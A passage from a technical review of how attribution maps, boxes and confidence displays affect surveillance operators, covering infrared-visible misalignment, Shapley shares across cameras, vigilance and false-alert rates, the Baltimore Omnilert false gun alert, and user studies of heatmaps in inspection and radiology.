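*AVID* (Raghavan, Rao and Selvi, 2026) measured the shift between infrared and visible frames in surveillance footage of birds and drones. It estimated the shift for each of 300 pairs of frames by finding the position where the two pictures matched best. The median shift was 1 pixel, but 32.3 percent of the pairs were off by more than 5 pixels. Among the 264 pairs with labelled targets, 16.3 percent were off by more than the width of a typical target in the frame. The search covered only 12 pixels in each direction, so some of the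 true shifts may be larger. An operator would see most marks in the right place, but about one in six would be completely beside the target, with no warning of which marks were wrong.

TriNetra's reliability score would not give that warning. Alignment is one of the score's five properties, but the system takes the alignment error from a separate step and assumes perfect alignment when no figure is available. In tests, the score hardly changed when the two images were misaligned.

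Some designers train the network to tolerate misalignment between the infrared and visible pictures. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) does this by shifting the infrared picture by up to 10 pixels during training. This may improve the output, but it makes an attribution map harder to match to the scene, because the network can now use a thermal pixel in one position as evidence about an object in another, and the map will mark the position of the thermal pixel.

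Drawing each map on the picture from its own camera avoids the error. *Strip-Fusion* (2026), a pedestrian detector, suits this display because it keeps a separate output for each camera and matches the boxes afterwards. Evaluators also need to check which camera the labels were made for. Zhang and colleagues note that datasets usually have labels for only one of the two, so a correct map on the other can get a poor IoU.

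### Dividing the score between the cameras

Two separate maps still do not show how much each camera contributed. An engineer can find out by running the detector with each combination of cameras. Suppose the anomaly scores are:

| Cameras available | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Visible only | 0.20 |
| Infrared only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.90 |

The visible camera adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if the infrared camera is already there. The Shapley value, the rule from game theory that KernelSHAP approximates, takes the average over the possible orders:

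visible share = ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.60)] = 0.20

infrared share = ½ × [(0.60 − 0.10) + (0.90 − 0.20)] = 0.60

The shares add up to 0.80, the difference between the score with both cameras and the score with neither. With two cameras, the shares can be calculated exactly in four runs of the detector. A third sensor would raise that to eight.

A summary such as "three quarters infrared" omits the fact, which the operator may need, that neither camera alone would have raised the alert if the threshold is 0.7. Alone, the visible camera adds 0.10 to the starting score and the infrared camera adds 0.50, for a total of 0.60, but together they add 0.80. The extra 0.20 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

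The shares also put the two maps on a common scale. If the engineer spreads 0.20 over the visible picture and 0.60 over the infrared one, and uses the same colour scale for both, the infrared map will generally look stronger.

### What it means to remove a camera

Most detectors can't run with an input missing, so the engineer has to replace it with something, and the shares depend on the replacement. *Towards Balanced Active Learning for Multimodal Classification* (2023) uses a vector of zeros, and *ShapKO* (2026) uses a substitute feature vector. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that receive video, sound and text, corrupts the input instead of removing it. For one of these models, Gemini 2.0, sound had a share of −0.24, which means that clean sound lowered its accuracy on average compared with corrupted sound.

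Removing both cameras' input at once causes particular problems. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that an all-zero input always gives the same prediction, which can depend on accidents of training such as the network's initial weights. One-class detectors also give blank frames high scores. If the four scores were 0.95 with neither camera, 0.90 with visible only, 0.85 with infrared only and 0.90 with both, the visible share would be 0 and the infrared share −0.05. This is the same alert as before, with a score of 0.90, but now neither camera seems to have caused it. For a fixed camera, the baseline should again be a recent empty frame, and any display of the shares should identify the baseline used.

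SHAPE and the benchmark divide a model's accuracy over a whole dataset among its inputs, which helps a designer decide whether to buy a second camera. An operator is asking about a single alert, and *Enhancing multimodal cooperation via sample-level modality valuation* (2023) calculates the shares for single examples, as in the fence calculation. *Lluna* (2026) cautions that in both cases the shares describe how an existing model uses its inputs, so they don't predict how well a model would do if it were retrained without one of them.

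### Sensors without a picture

Sound can also be assigned a share of the alert score, but that share can't be mapped to a region of the frame. *Multimodal Attention-Enhanced Feature Fusion-based Weekly Supervised Anomaly Violence Detection* (2024) combines visible video, optical flow and sound. If sound contributed 0.5 of a total score of 0.8 in such a system, a heatmap could account for at most the other 0.3, but it would look just as strong if it were scaled to the full colour range. A line of text saying that the alert came mostly from sound would be more accurate, and an attribution over time could show which second of the recording mattered.

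The same goes for radar and radio receivers. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset for detecting drones from the air, includes both alongside visible and thermal cameras. A radar can measure where an object is, so a system could plot that position on the video. But the point would show only the measured location, and it would be wrong to attribute part of the score to the pixels there.

### Fused anomaly detectors and their weight maps

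Several recent anomaly detectors combine visible video with data other than thermal video. *Event Stream based Multi-Modal Video Anomaly Detection* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds an event camera, which records changes in brightness. *Just Dance with π!* (Majhi, D'Amicantonio and colleagues, 2025) uses body pose, depth, optical flow, object outlines and text, but only during training.

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive 3D Multimodal Feature Fusion for Abnormal Behavior Recognition in Low-Light Conditions*, combine thermal and visible video. They filmed 225 videos of behaviour such as fighting, running and leaving a bag behind, with the two cameras mounted together. A person-detection network draws boxes on a merged version of the two videos, and the system cuts the same boxes out of both. A separate network for each camera extracts features from the cut-outs, and a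 fusion step combines them. The system then measures how similar the combined features are to the average for normal behaviour, and marks the clip as abnormal if the similarity is low. The best version was 92.6 percent accurate.

The fusion step computes a weight map for each camera, intended to favour the thermal camera in dark parts of the picture and the visible camera in well-lit parts. The paper neither displays nor tests these maps. Its details suggest that the maps contain no regions, so they could not explain to an operator which parts of the picture mattered for each camera. Before fusion, each camera's features are reduced to a single cell that covers the whole cut-out and all 16 frames.

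Such a weight could at most indicate which camera counted for more, and it might not even do that. The method divides each weight map by its sum. If the sum is taken over positions in the map, a map with one cell always gets the value 1, so both cameras receive the same weight regardless of what they recorded. If the sum is taken over the two cameras, the weight does compare them, but by the size of their features, without taking the anomaly score into account. As with attention weights, a camera with a large weight may contribute little to the result. The Shapley calculation would show which camera counted for more in any one clip. It requires four runs of the detector and a recording of normal behaviour to replace the missing camera's video.

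## Do highlights help operators find and verify events?

A box that does not explain an alert can still help operators if it draws their attention to an intruder they would have missed, or lets them check the alert in ten seconds instead of twenty. How much it can help depends on how well operators do without it.

### Watching without help

Operators of closed-circuit television (CCTV) miss many of the events they watch for. In *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, Donald, Donald and Thatcher (2015) had 42 full-time operators watch a 90-minute video for four types of behaviour. They found no vigilance decrement, a fall in detection as a watch goes on, in the group as a whole.

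They then tested 31 novices and divided the professionals into generalists and specialists by the kind of surveillance they did at work. Novices and generalists got worse over time. Specialists held steady for the first hour and then improved, so the professionals' flat average had hidden opposite trends. Overall, the 73 participants detected only half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms.

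A cue could therefore help with both kinds of error, by directing people to events they overlook and by helping them see that a suspicious movement is harmless. Breaks and shorter shifts might help novices and generalists, but they would not prevent the errors people make before they tire.

Real control rooms differ from this test in ways that probably make detection harder. Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026), in *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, cite an estimate that an operator in a local police station might meet one critical incident every four days. They ran their own study at Quebec City's airport, where operators face a wall of 60 camera views while they answer calls, write reports and coordinate staff. Unlike participants in a 90-minute test, who know that there is something to find, operators on an ordinary shift usually have nothing to find, and a colleague may be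 talking to them when an incident occurs.

### Why most of the work is verification

Because events are rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alerts. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 clips, of which 10 contain an event. It catches 90 percent of the events and wrongly flags 1 percent of the normal clips:

real alerts = 0.90 × 10 = 9

false alerts = 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

Only about one alert in twelve is real. The proportion depends heavily on how often events happen, although the detector itself stays the same:

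| Events in 10,000 clips | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

If each clip lasts ten seconds, 10,000 clips are about 28 hours of video. A site with ten events in that time would be busy, so the last row is more realistic for most cameras.

If the operator needs 20 seconds to check an alert, the 109 alerts in the case with 10 events take her about 36 minutes, including 33 minutes on false ones. A highlight that halves the time per check saves 18 minutes, even if she finds no more events. *Hotspot*, a proposal for a surveillance display, notes that false alarms distract operators and can make them worse at the job. The display is meant to let operators dismiss these alarms quickly.

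A highlight can also change what she decides. If she wrongly accepts 5 percent of the false alerts, she sends a guard out 5 times for nothing, alongside 9 trips for real events. If a vivid box makes false alerts more convincing and she accepts 10 percent of them, the needless trips outnumber the real ones. Because there are so many false alerts, a small change in her judgement can add many needless trips.

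### Marks on events, and marks on nothing

Most experiments on surveillance operators have tested boxes or other alert marks, often simulated, rather than attribution maps. They show the value of pointing operators to a location, but can't show whether explaining the alert also helps. When researchers place the marks themselves, there is no anomaly score for the marks to explain. Researchers have tested heatmaps more in other kinds of work, such as factory inspection.

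Rogowitz, Topkara and colleagues (2015), in *Perceptual evaluation of visual alerts in surveillance videos*, simulated a surveillance algorithm at two settings. At the sensitive setting, the alerts marked every event but also many non-events. At the less sensitive setting, they marked 70 percent of the events and raised fewer false alarms. A third condition had no alerts. Each participant worked under all three conditions, over three separate days.

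People were more likely to respond to an event when it was marked. In their first session with alerts, they raised almost twice as many false alarms as they did without alerts, because they reacted to false marks before giving them deliberate attention. The false alarm rate fell just as sharply in later sessions, as they learned to discount the false marks.

The researchers also calculated each observer's precision:

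precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)

The sensitive setting gave the highest precision, but only after practice. This partly supports using a detector that marks everything suspicious, provided its users have had time to learn how it behaves. A one-day trial would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Precision doesn't account for missed events, though. An observer who responds to 8 of 10 events and to 2 harmless movements has a precision of 0.8. One who responds to 4 of the 10 events and nothing else has a precision of 1, despite missing 6. An employer would also want to see the share of events detected.

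It is also uncertain how well the learning would carry over to a control room. An operator whose alerts are 99 percent false gets very little practice at recognising real events and may learn to dismiss nearly everything. A software update or a change of season could also produce new kinds of false marks, and she might have to learn again.

### Bringing the right camera forward

An operator facing a wall of 60 cameras may find it hardest to choose which one to look at. *I spy with my AI* (2023) describes an experiment in a virtual-reality control room where a support system brought forward the video streams that contained detections and drew rectangles around the targets. Operators performed better with this support. They also used less mental effort, as measured by their own reports and by the size of their pupils, which widen with effort. The benefit appeared whether the researchers had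 set the other demands on the operators high or low.

The result supports bringing a stream forward and marking it with a rectangle, but doesn't show how much the rectangle contributed. Moving one stream out of 60 to the front removes 59 pictures from the search, while the rectangle only narrows the search within the remaining picture. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare four displays: no support, a stream brought forward without a rectangle, rectangles on streams left in place, and both together. For a camera like the one at the depot fence, where a single figure stands in an empty scene, most of the benefit could well come from bringing the stream forward.

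A system can also direct attention without detecting any events. EyeFrame, which Marois and colleagues review, tracked the gaze of people who each controlled 4 to 10 search-and-rescue agents, and put red frames around the map panels they had neglected longest. People using EyeFrame rescued more targets than people in two comparison conditions, especially when they were watching more than six agents.

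Scantracker, which Marois and colleagues developed for surveillance, applies the same idea to cameras. It flags cameras the operator has ignored, warns her when she stares at one for too long, and suggests a short break when her eye movements indicate that her vigilance is fading. In a 2018 simulation with eight camera feeds, people who used Scantracker spent less time on visual search but detected no more incidents than people without it. This differs from the EyeFrame result, possibly because a neglected rescue agent usually needs something from its controller, whereas a neglected camera usually shows nothing of interest.

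The Scantracker result suggests that a highlight can move an operator's eyes, or make her scan more efficiently, without helping her find anything, so overlays should not be judged on those measures alone. The airport study also could not establish whether the highlights helped operators find events, because security considerations kept the researchers from intervening in live surveillance. They instead collected workload ratings and opinions from four operators who used Scantracker and six who worked without it.

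### Showing how sure the system is

An alert can carry information other than a location, such as the system's confidence. Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, built a simulated system that helped people detect and track targets and gave them different levels of information about its confidence. Participants reported their workload, and their performance on a second task measured how much mental capacity the main task left spare. Reliable confidence information lowered workload and raised spare capacity.

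Such information could help with the 109 alerts in the earlier example. Suppose the system labels 20 of them "high confidence", and these include 8 of the 9 real events. An operator who starts with those 20 finds 8 events in under 7 minutes. If the labels were random, 20 alerts would contain fewer than 2 real events on average, and starting with them would not help her.

The benefit that Dadashi and colleagues found therefore depends on the displayed confidence figure being reliable. A raw anomaly score is not reliable in this sense, because a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 percent of such alerts are real. An engineer has to group past alerts by score and calculate the share of each group that was genuine, which the display can then show. Where real events are as rare as one in four days, collecting enough of them could take months.

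AI support can also make people more confident while they make more mistakes. *A novel approach to a hybrid security system* compared trained and untrained people on surveillance tasks with and without AI support. The support made work faster but sometimes increased errors, particularly among untrained participants. It also raised the untrained participants' trust and confidence. People who make more mistakes and feel surer of their decisions are unlikely to ask a colleague for a second look. Among trained participants, the support reduced mental workload. This fits what Rogowitz and colleagues found over three sessions, although learning how one set of alerts behaves is narrower than training in surveillance.

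### What cues cost

A mark draws an operator's attention to one place and away from others, which makes events that the system fails to mark easier to miss. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a thesis on augmented-reality aids, considers searches with a vague goal, such as looking for any weapon. If the system cannot find every target, the person using it has two searches to do, one for the marked targets and one for the rest. An operator who is busy with the marked targets risks inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else.

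The size of the loss determines whether the system helps overall. Suppose there are 10 events, and the operator finds half of them unaided, the same proportion as Donald and colleagues' participants, and 95 percent of those that are marked. The 95 percent is invented, as are the remaining figures in the table.

| Events with a mark | Share of unmarked events she finds | Events found in total |
|---|---|---|
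| 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 7 | 50% | 8.15 |
| 7 | 10% | 6.95 |
| 4 | 10% | 4.4 |

If the system marks 7 events, the operator finds more than she would without it, even if she nearly stops looking elsewhere, but if it marks only 4, she would find more with it switched off. The total can also hide which events she misses. Detectors tend to miss loiterers and empty guard booths, which are the events for which a site most needs a person watching.

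The other drawback of highlights is that they can mark the wrong thing, and operators may follow them without checking, a tendency called automation bias. *Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (2024) examined this bias in a search task with an augmented-reality headset, where a real object-recognition network, YOLOv5, supplied the cues. The 53 participants were in two groups, one with cues that were always right and one with cues that were right 88.9 percent of the time. The researchers compared both with unaided search. Cueing could improve performance and shorten the search, but the experiment focused on the harm from a wrong cue after eight correct ones.

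Research on cued search has found that cues giving a target's location help more than cues showing what it looks like, but people are also more likely to follow the most effective cues without question when those cues are wrong. Making a box more eye-catching is therefore not necessarily an improvement.

A box on a surveillance display can mark the wrong place even when the alert is real. If a system copied its boxes from the infrared picture to the visible one, about one in six would miss the target in footage like that of Raghavan and colleagues. An operator with 9 real alerts would then see one or two boxes on empty background. If she had learned to judge an alert by what is inside the box, she would dismiss those events and record them as false alarms.

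### Thermal and aerial video

These experiments used surveillance simulations and headsets, so they are only indirect evidence about operators who watch thermal video or drone footage. Both kinds of footage change the balance between finding an event and verifying it.

On a cold night, a box around a person on a thermal display saves little time because the person already stands out. Near thermal crossover, when the person blends into the background, a box helps much more, but the operator is also least able to check it. If the detector correctly marks a man she cannot see on her screen, the box looks to her exactly like a false alarm. Rogowitz and colleagues' observers learned with practice to discount false marks, and she could learn in the same way to discount correct ones. A button that stretches the contrast inside the box would let her check.

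Verification is generally harder on thermal video. An operator may see that a man is holding something cooler than his hand, but not whether it is a tool or a bottle. A highlight can't add the missing detail, but the system could use its location to show the same place on a visible-light camera, if there is one and there is enough light.

Time is the main constraint in aerial search because the camera keeps moving. If a drone flies at 10 metres a second and its picture covers 50 metres of ground along the flight path, each spot is in view for 5 seconds. An operator who needs 3 seconds to examine each highlight can check at most 20 a minute. A program that highlights unusual colours to find a lost hiker's jacket will also highlight flowers, litter and odd rocks. If it produces 30 highlights a minute, the operator has to leave a third of them unchecked and has no time to look at the rest of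 the ground.

A thermal camera would mark sun-warmed stones and animals instead of flowers. With either camera, the designer has to choose a threshold that suits the operator's pace as well as the detector's accuracy. Saving the marked pictures for review on the ground removes the time limit, but a missing person then has to wait until the flight is over.

### The Baltimore alert

On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn detained four students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, software that searches images from ordinary security cameras for firearms, had mistaken a bag of crisps in one student's hands for a gun. Omnilert looks for one kind of object rather than anything unusual, so it is not an anomaly detector, but the people who receive its alerts must also decide whether each one is real.

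Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes how the process should work. Trained safety staff review each alert and either validate or cancel it. If they validate it, they notify the police. If they cancel it, nobody takes further action. Other administrators receive alerts and cancellations only for their information. The statement also gives the times for that evening:

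| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a facilitator from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

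The people who judged the alert came to different conclusions. An Omnilert spokesperson told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that the company's staff had verified and forwarded it within seconds (*A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*). The three officials at the next stage cancelled the alert, but the principal then treated it as a possible threat. Police showed the picture to the student, who told The Baltimore Banner that it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert declined to release the image.

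The four students sued in November 2026. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026) reports that, according to their complaint, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90 percent. No court has ruled on the allegations. If the rating is as the complaint describes, a reader could easily misunderstand it. The Baltimore Banner reported that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that fewer than 1 percent of the district's alerts had required a call to the police. Unless ratings that high were very unusual, 90 percent cannot have meant a nine-in-ten chance of a real gun.

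When real threats are rare, even a good detector's alerts will probably be mostly false. In *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, one of the students' lawyers told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Across the 7,000 cameras cited in the district's statement, that would be one false alarm per camera about every 19 months. Few engineers would call that a bad detector, but safety staff would still have to cancel more than 4,000 false alerts a year.

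The staff responsible for verifying this alert did so correctly within two minutes, and the failure came afterwards. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed the link to the video, and paused the video to enlarge the picture. The inspector noted in the report that someone zooming in on the hand on a phone can miss the cancellation message. The principal said they learned of the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds. The students' lawyers say the principal overrode the cancellation, but according to the inspector, the principal did not know about it.

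The enlarged hand was a misleading cue that kept the principal's attention on the part of the screen that looked dangerous, while the most important fact was elsewhere. A box around the hand could have made this more likely.

A box also would not have shown what triggered the software. A company spokesperson blamed the way the bag was lit and other problems with the image. The inspector's report attributed the alert to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, which held an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers. The same box fits both explanations. An engineer could test them by running the software on two edited versions of the frame, one with the hand empty and one with the bag in an open palm.

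Earlier, in January 2025, the same product failed to detect a hidden gun before a fatal shooting at Antioch High School, according to CBS News. A camera can't see a gun under clothing, so no highlight would have appeared, and anyone who relied on highlights would have had no reason to look.

The inspector recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train staff and police regularly, and have everyone use Omnilert's app so that they all see alerts in the same format. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* explains that the report also found the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved. A designer could reduce the risk of someone missing a cancellation by printing the alert's current status across the picture, so that it stays visible when someone zooms in and appears in any screenshot. At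 7:17, a picture with "cancelled" across the student's hand would have helped the principal more than a better map of why the software had raised the alert.

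## Do highlights help people understand and correct the detector?

An operator can use a bounding box to find a man at a fence without learning when the detector is likely to be wrong. Even a faithful heatmap helps her only if she interprets it correctly. If she sees frozen ground highlighted and concludes that something must be lying there, she would have been better off without the heatmap.

Most experiments on this question used classifiers and still images, so they are indirect evidence about anomaly detectors for video.

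### How trust can rise without accuracy

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its output for a new picture. They can also count how often people overrule the model when it is wrong, or build a bias into the model, such as reliance on captions, and see who notices. Many studies just ask people how much they trust the model, which is the weakest measure because an explanation can raise trust without improving anyone's decisions.

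On a yes-or-no task, a person is right when she follows a correct output or overrules a wrong one:

accuracy = share of outputs that are correct × share of those she follows + share of outputs that are wrong × share of those she overrules

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 pictures, and a reviewer decides whether to follow each output. Without a heatmap, she follows 80 percent of the correct outputs and overrules 60 percent of the wrong ones, so she gets 64 + 12 = 76 pictures right. With a heatmap, she follows 85 percent of the correct outputs and overrules 40 percent of the wrong ones, so she gets 68 + 8 = 76 right. Her accuracy is the same, but she now agrees with the model on 80 pictures instead of 72, and would probably say she trusts it more.

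Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps and found this pattern in several. One reason is that people tend to infer that a model is right when its map highlights an informative part of the picture.

The quality of the maps made little difference. In an experiment by Chu and colleagues that Müller describes, people estimated the age of faces about as accurately with distorted maps as with normal ones. Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed maps could even be a disadvantage, because participants agreed with the model whether or not it was correct. More plausible maps may therefore persuade people to accept the model's answers without being more useful.

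The review covered 68 studies of real attribution maps on still images and excluded video. Of these studies, 47 compared showing people a map with showing them no explanation. Some benefit appeared in 26 of the 47 (55 percent), some null effect in 33 (70 percent) and some negative effect in 14 (30 percent). The percentages add up to more than 100 because a study with several conditions or measures can count more than once. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical analyses of people's performance.

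Müller separates tasks in which people judge the model from tasks in which they judge the picture. Benefits were more common in the first kind, where maps tended to help most when the model was wrong. In the second kind, maps helped only when the model was right. An engineer looking for faults is doing the first kind of task, but an operator deciding whether an alert is real is judging the picture, so the less encouraging results apply to her.

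### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to anticipate its mistakes. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, using a neural network that labels objects in photographs and 64 people with technical backgrounds. For each of 14 new photographs, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's answers, then predicted whether the network would find a cat or a horse in the new one.

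Half of the participants also saw attribution maps for the 12 examples, but not for the new photograph. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of each earlier layer in turn until it reaches the pixels.

Participants with maps predicted the network's output correctly 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 55.1 percent for those without, a difference of less than one photograph in 14. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, wrongly in four of them, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71 percent, higher than either group.

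Participants were worst at predicting the network's mistakes. Across both groups, they correctly predicted its output for 79 percent of the photographs in which it correctly found the animal, but for only 47 percent of those in which it reported an animal that was not there and 37 percent of those in which it missed one. The maps for missed animals were of little use because they usually highlighted very little. An operator who wants to know which intruders a detector will miss would have the same difficulty, since an ordinary map of a low score highlights almost nothing.

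The maps did change what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to, and counted how many of the features they named were things a map could mark, such as ears, legs or an outline. These made up 84 percent of the features that participants with maps named, and 55 percent for participants without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background and colour.

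That shift could mislead an engineer whose detector gives higher scores to greyscale video. She may list the objects highlighted in the maps but miss the camera setting that raises the scores.

### Finding a bias

Maps were most consistently useful for finding faults in a model. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, which Müller reviews, participants who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale and more likely to recommend a normal one. Professional developers said in interviews that maps helped them form and test ideas about which features a model was using.

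Adebayo and colleagues found that maps helped people judge a model that relied on a spurious correlation, such as a background that often appears with one category. Maps did not help when the training labels were wrong, when the model's weights had been reset, or when the pictures were unlike the training data. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge the model by its answers.

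Frozen ground looks unlike the training data of a detector trained on summer images, so this result is a reason for caution. But these participants were looking at classifiers. A one-class detector's error map is designed to mark whatever is unfamiliar, and might make such a fault easier to recognise.

Even when maps revealed a bias, people did not completely reject the biased model. Maps are also better at showing that a model relies on something irrelevant than at showing that it does not. An experiment by Achtibat and colleagues found this asymmetry and a large difference between methods. Participants could detect reliance on an irrelevant feature with Grad-CAM maps, but did no better than chance with integrated gradients.

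Experienced developers can also stop looking for problems too soon. Müller describes interviews by Balayn and colleagues in which maps encouraged confirmation bias. Developers settled on one apparent problem after a few examples and did not search for others. An engineer who sees three heatmaps that highlight a fence may suspect that the fence affects the detector, but to find out how often it does, she has to edit the fence out of many clips and run the detector again.

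### Following and overruling the model

The best evidence that heatmaps can improve real work comes from inspection. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested preregistered hypotheses in two experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. In the other, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one lesion. All participants saw an AI system's score, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heatmap.

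The factory system worked much like a one-class detector. It compared each photograph with photographs of faultless boards, using structural similarity, the measure of local patterns that Nguyen and Meunier used on video from a train. A board that differed too much got a low quality score. The heatmap coloured each pixel by how much it differed from the same place on a faultless board. The radiology system was a neural network trained on 224,316 X-rays, and its heatmaps came from Grad-CAM.

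The table gives the average results in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items judged correctly and the share of sound items judged correctly.

| Measure | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
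| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points in the factory and 4.7 in radiology, without slowing people down. With heatmaps, the average factory worker found about 26 of the 28 defects instead of 23, and rejected fewer than one good board instead of about eight.

Most of the gain came from workers following the factory system when it was right, and it was wrong about only 5 of the 200 boards. On average, workers with heatmaps made about ten more correct decisions than workers without them on the 195 boards that the system judged correctly, but only half a correct decision more on the other 5. The system alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 percent. Workers who saw only its score did worse than that, and workers who also saw heatmaps did slightly better.

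Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help experts both follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones. In radiology, heatmaps only helped experts follow correct outputs. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong outputs than those without, although with only 5 wrong outputs per person the difference was about a third of an X-ray. They found no more lesions, and their improvement came from healthy X-rays, where they raised about 10 false alarms each instead of 14.

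The source of the gain matters for surveillance, where following every alert would be a bad policy. The factory system was right about 26 of the 29 boards it flagged. The detector in the earlier example, with 9 real alerts and 100 false ones, is right about one time in twelve. If heatmaps changed an operator's decisions on those alerts as much as they changed the radiologists', she would accept about one more real alert and about seven more false ones.

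These experiments also don't show whether the explanation helped or only the location, because no group saw a plain box around the suspected defect. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online who had no experience of the product. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, a gain similar to the factory workers', even though they couldn't check the heatmap against knowledge of circuit boards as an experienced worker can. This suggests that much of the benefit came from pointing to the right part of the board, as a cue does in a control room.

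Müller likewise expects maps to be most useful when people have to find a target, because a map shows where something is and little else. The review could not test this because the studies of target detection always showed participants the model's output and the map together, so the map's effect could not be separated from the model's.

### When the highlight marks the wrong place

If highlights help people by directing their attention, highlights in the wrong place should hurt their performance. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2024) tested this in two experiments that simulated inspection in a chocolate factory. Participants decided whether a mould contained any faulty bars. They always saw the AI system's verdict, and in half of the experiment they also saw highlights on the area meant to justify it.

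Highlights made people faster. They reduced errors when the system detected the fault and highlighted it, but increased them when the highlight marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere. Eye tracking showed that this happened because participants with highlights spent less time searching the rest of the mould, so they looked at the fault less often. Participants also differed greatly from one another.

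The results of the two factory studies conflict less than they appear to. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld deliberately included misplaced highlights, whereas Senoner and colleagues used whatever heatmaps their system produced. That system caught 26 of 28 defects by comparing each board with faultless ones, so its heatmaps probably marked the defect in most cases. The workers also had a picture of a faultless board next to each photograph, which made it easy to check a highlighted spot.

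Highlights could help people find more faults on average while making some faults much harder to find. Suppose a person finds 80 percent of faults without highlights, 95 percent with a correct highlight and 50 percent with a misplaced one. If one highlight in six is misplaced, she finds 87.5 percent overall, but still only half of the faults with misplaced highlights. If one in three is misplaced, she finds 80 percent overall, the same as without highlights.

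In surveillance, misplaced highlights may not be random. If a detector always marks the most active region, an intruder could learn to exploit this by working quietly beside a busy road. An average over all events would hide the problem, so a trial should report correct and misplaced highlights separately.

### The average effect is small

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines results from 33 studies of people choosing between categories with the help of AI. "XAI" stands for explainable AI. The studies were not limited to images or heatmaps. Haag expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary.

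When people used an AI that explained its answers, most of the benefit came from the answers rather than the explanations. These people outperformed people with no aid by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people who had the AI without explanations by only 0.09 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of individual accuracy were 10 percentage points, these differences would be about 5 points and 1 point.

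Even the 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterwards. The effect of adding explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

On the same scale, the gains that Senoner and colleagues found are about 1.0 for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, if the groups in each experiment were roughly equal in size. Both are far above the average. One likely reason is that a defect on a circuit board is small, has a definite location and is easy to confirm once someone points to it. Another is that workers without heatmaps often overruled a very accurate system, so they had a lot of room to improve.

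An intruder in a crowded street resembles the circuit board in these respects, but a man who has been loitering for an hour does not, because an operator who looks at the highlighted place sees only a man standing there. The designer of a new display can reasonably start by expecting the average from Haag, but has more reason for optimism when the operator's difficulty is knowing where to look.

### Sonar images, drone alerts and hotel rooms

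Richard and colleagues (2023) tested attribution maps with experts who classified mines in sonar images, a task closer to thermal surveillance than classifying everyday photographs. According to Müller's review, the maps did not increase the experts' accuracy, and the experiment was among those in which maps slowed people down or overloaded them. Sonar images, like thermal ones, lack the colours that help people recognise objects in ordinary photographs, so a map that marks the right shape may still leave an expert unsure what the shape is.

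Alerts can be explained without maps. In a student experiment in Denmark, eight people, five of whom worked for the emergency management agency, responded to alerts from five simulated drones searching for a missing person. Every alert came with a photograph and a red box. In half the sessions, the display also showed the type of object, its colours and a confidence value.

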